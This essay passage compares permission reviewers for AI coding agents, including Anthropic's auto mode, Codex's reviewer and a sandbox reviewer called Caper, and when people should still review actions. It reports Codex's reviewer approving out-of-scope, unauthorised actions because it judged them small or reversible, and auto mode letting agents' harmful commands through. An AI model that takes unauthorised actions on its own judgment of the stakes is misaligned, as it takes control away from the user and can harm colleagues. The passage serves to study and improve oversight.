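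Anthropic had good reasons to add the second pass. With the first pass alone, an agent would reach its twentieth block after about 235 ordinary actions, and annoyed users might turn off the checks. Most mistakes by a coding agent also do far less harm than 5,000 interruptions. But the reviewer applies the same two passes whether an action affects a scratch file or a live database. If it had even a rough estimate of the harm, it could use the second pass to overturn blocks on minor actions and send the serious ones to the user.

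Codex has the opposite problem, because its reviewer can approve an action the user hasn't authorised if it judges the consequences to be mild. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the scope stated, the reviewer rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its reasons for 15 of those 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

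Under the cost rule, most of those approvals were probably mistakes. If a low rating for authorisation means a 90% chance that the action is wrong, asking a reliable user is worthwhile when a wrong action would do more than 1.1 times the harm of an interruption. A colleague whose job disappears would probably rate the harm higher than that, even if the job is easy to restart.

A model that judges a command by its consequences also has to know what they will be, and the command's text may not show them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run one of the project's tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a harmless version, with the same request and command but a tool that does no damage. When auto mode reviewed the commands, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

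The researchers' own reviewer, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes, what it prints and which connections it attempts. A model then compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper undoes them if the model rejects them. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, only 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and Caper blocked 2% of their harmless counterparts.

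Predicting a command's effects didn't work nearly as well as observing them. A model that predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to prevented slightly more harm than Caper but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observation therefore lets an assistant be careful about high-stakes cases without questioning everything, but only when the software can contain and reverse the effects. Caper runs commands with the network switched off because a sent message can't be taken back, so an assistant like Muse couldn't have tried out Robb's message to the buyer this way.

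### Written rules and learned ones

Even so, a written rule could have prevented the harm to Robb. Auto mode now blocks sending sensitive details to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. Robb had tapped "Allow Always", which a model trained on his approvals would have counted in favour of sending his address. But he had never said that this buyer could have it, so a reviewer that applied the rule correctly would have stopped the message.

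As the example shows, the main advantage of written rules is that they don't depend on how often a danger has come up or whether users were paying attention. A company can respond to a single incident by adding a rule that takes effect immediately, as the Electric Elves team could with its users' constraints. People can also check the rules for gaps, which is much harder to do with a trained model's weights.

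In the running example, auto mode's March rates give a loss of about 8,540, compared with 43,500 for a model that perfectly imitates users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of dangerous action. In Yang and colleagues' test, auto mode missed an average of about 54% of out-of-scope requests over three rounds. If it missed the harmful requests in the running example at the same rate, the loss would be about 27,000 before counting false blocks.

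Learned policies still have an advantage when good labels are available. Beno cites Rafe and Das (2026), who found that classifiers trained on labelled examples of a task can outperform general models that judge from a description. A log can also contain habits that the user never thought to write down and that no developer could put into a default rule. If Alex has always deleted only his own files, a model trained on his history might flag the agent's choice of someone else's file, provided the log records who owns each file.

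### When people should still review

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action carefully. In August, after finding that auto mode outperformed its testers, Anthropic still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A careful user has a particular advantage over a model that follows written rules when only the user knows the relevant limit. Alex would recognise a colleague's file in a list of deletions even if he had forgotten to tell the agent to leave it alone. Nobody has measured how often users catch such mistakes, and those who approve out of habit would probably miss most of them.

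Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed, uses auto mode for most of his work, which he does in sessions of about twenty minutes. When a session can change the company's live systems, he switches auto mode off and checks each of the agent's actions himself. He decides whether to use auto mode by weighing the time it saves against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".
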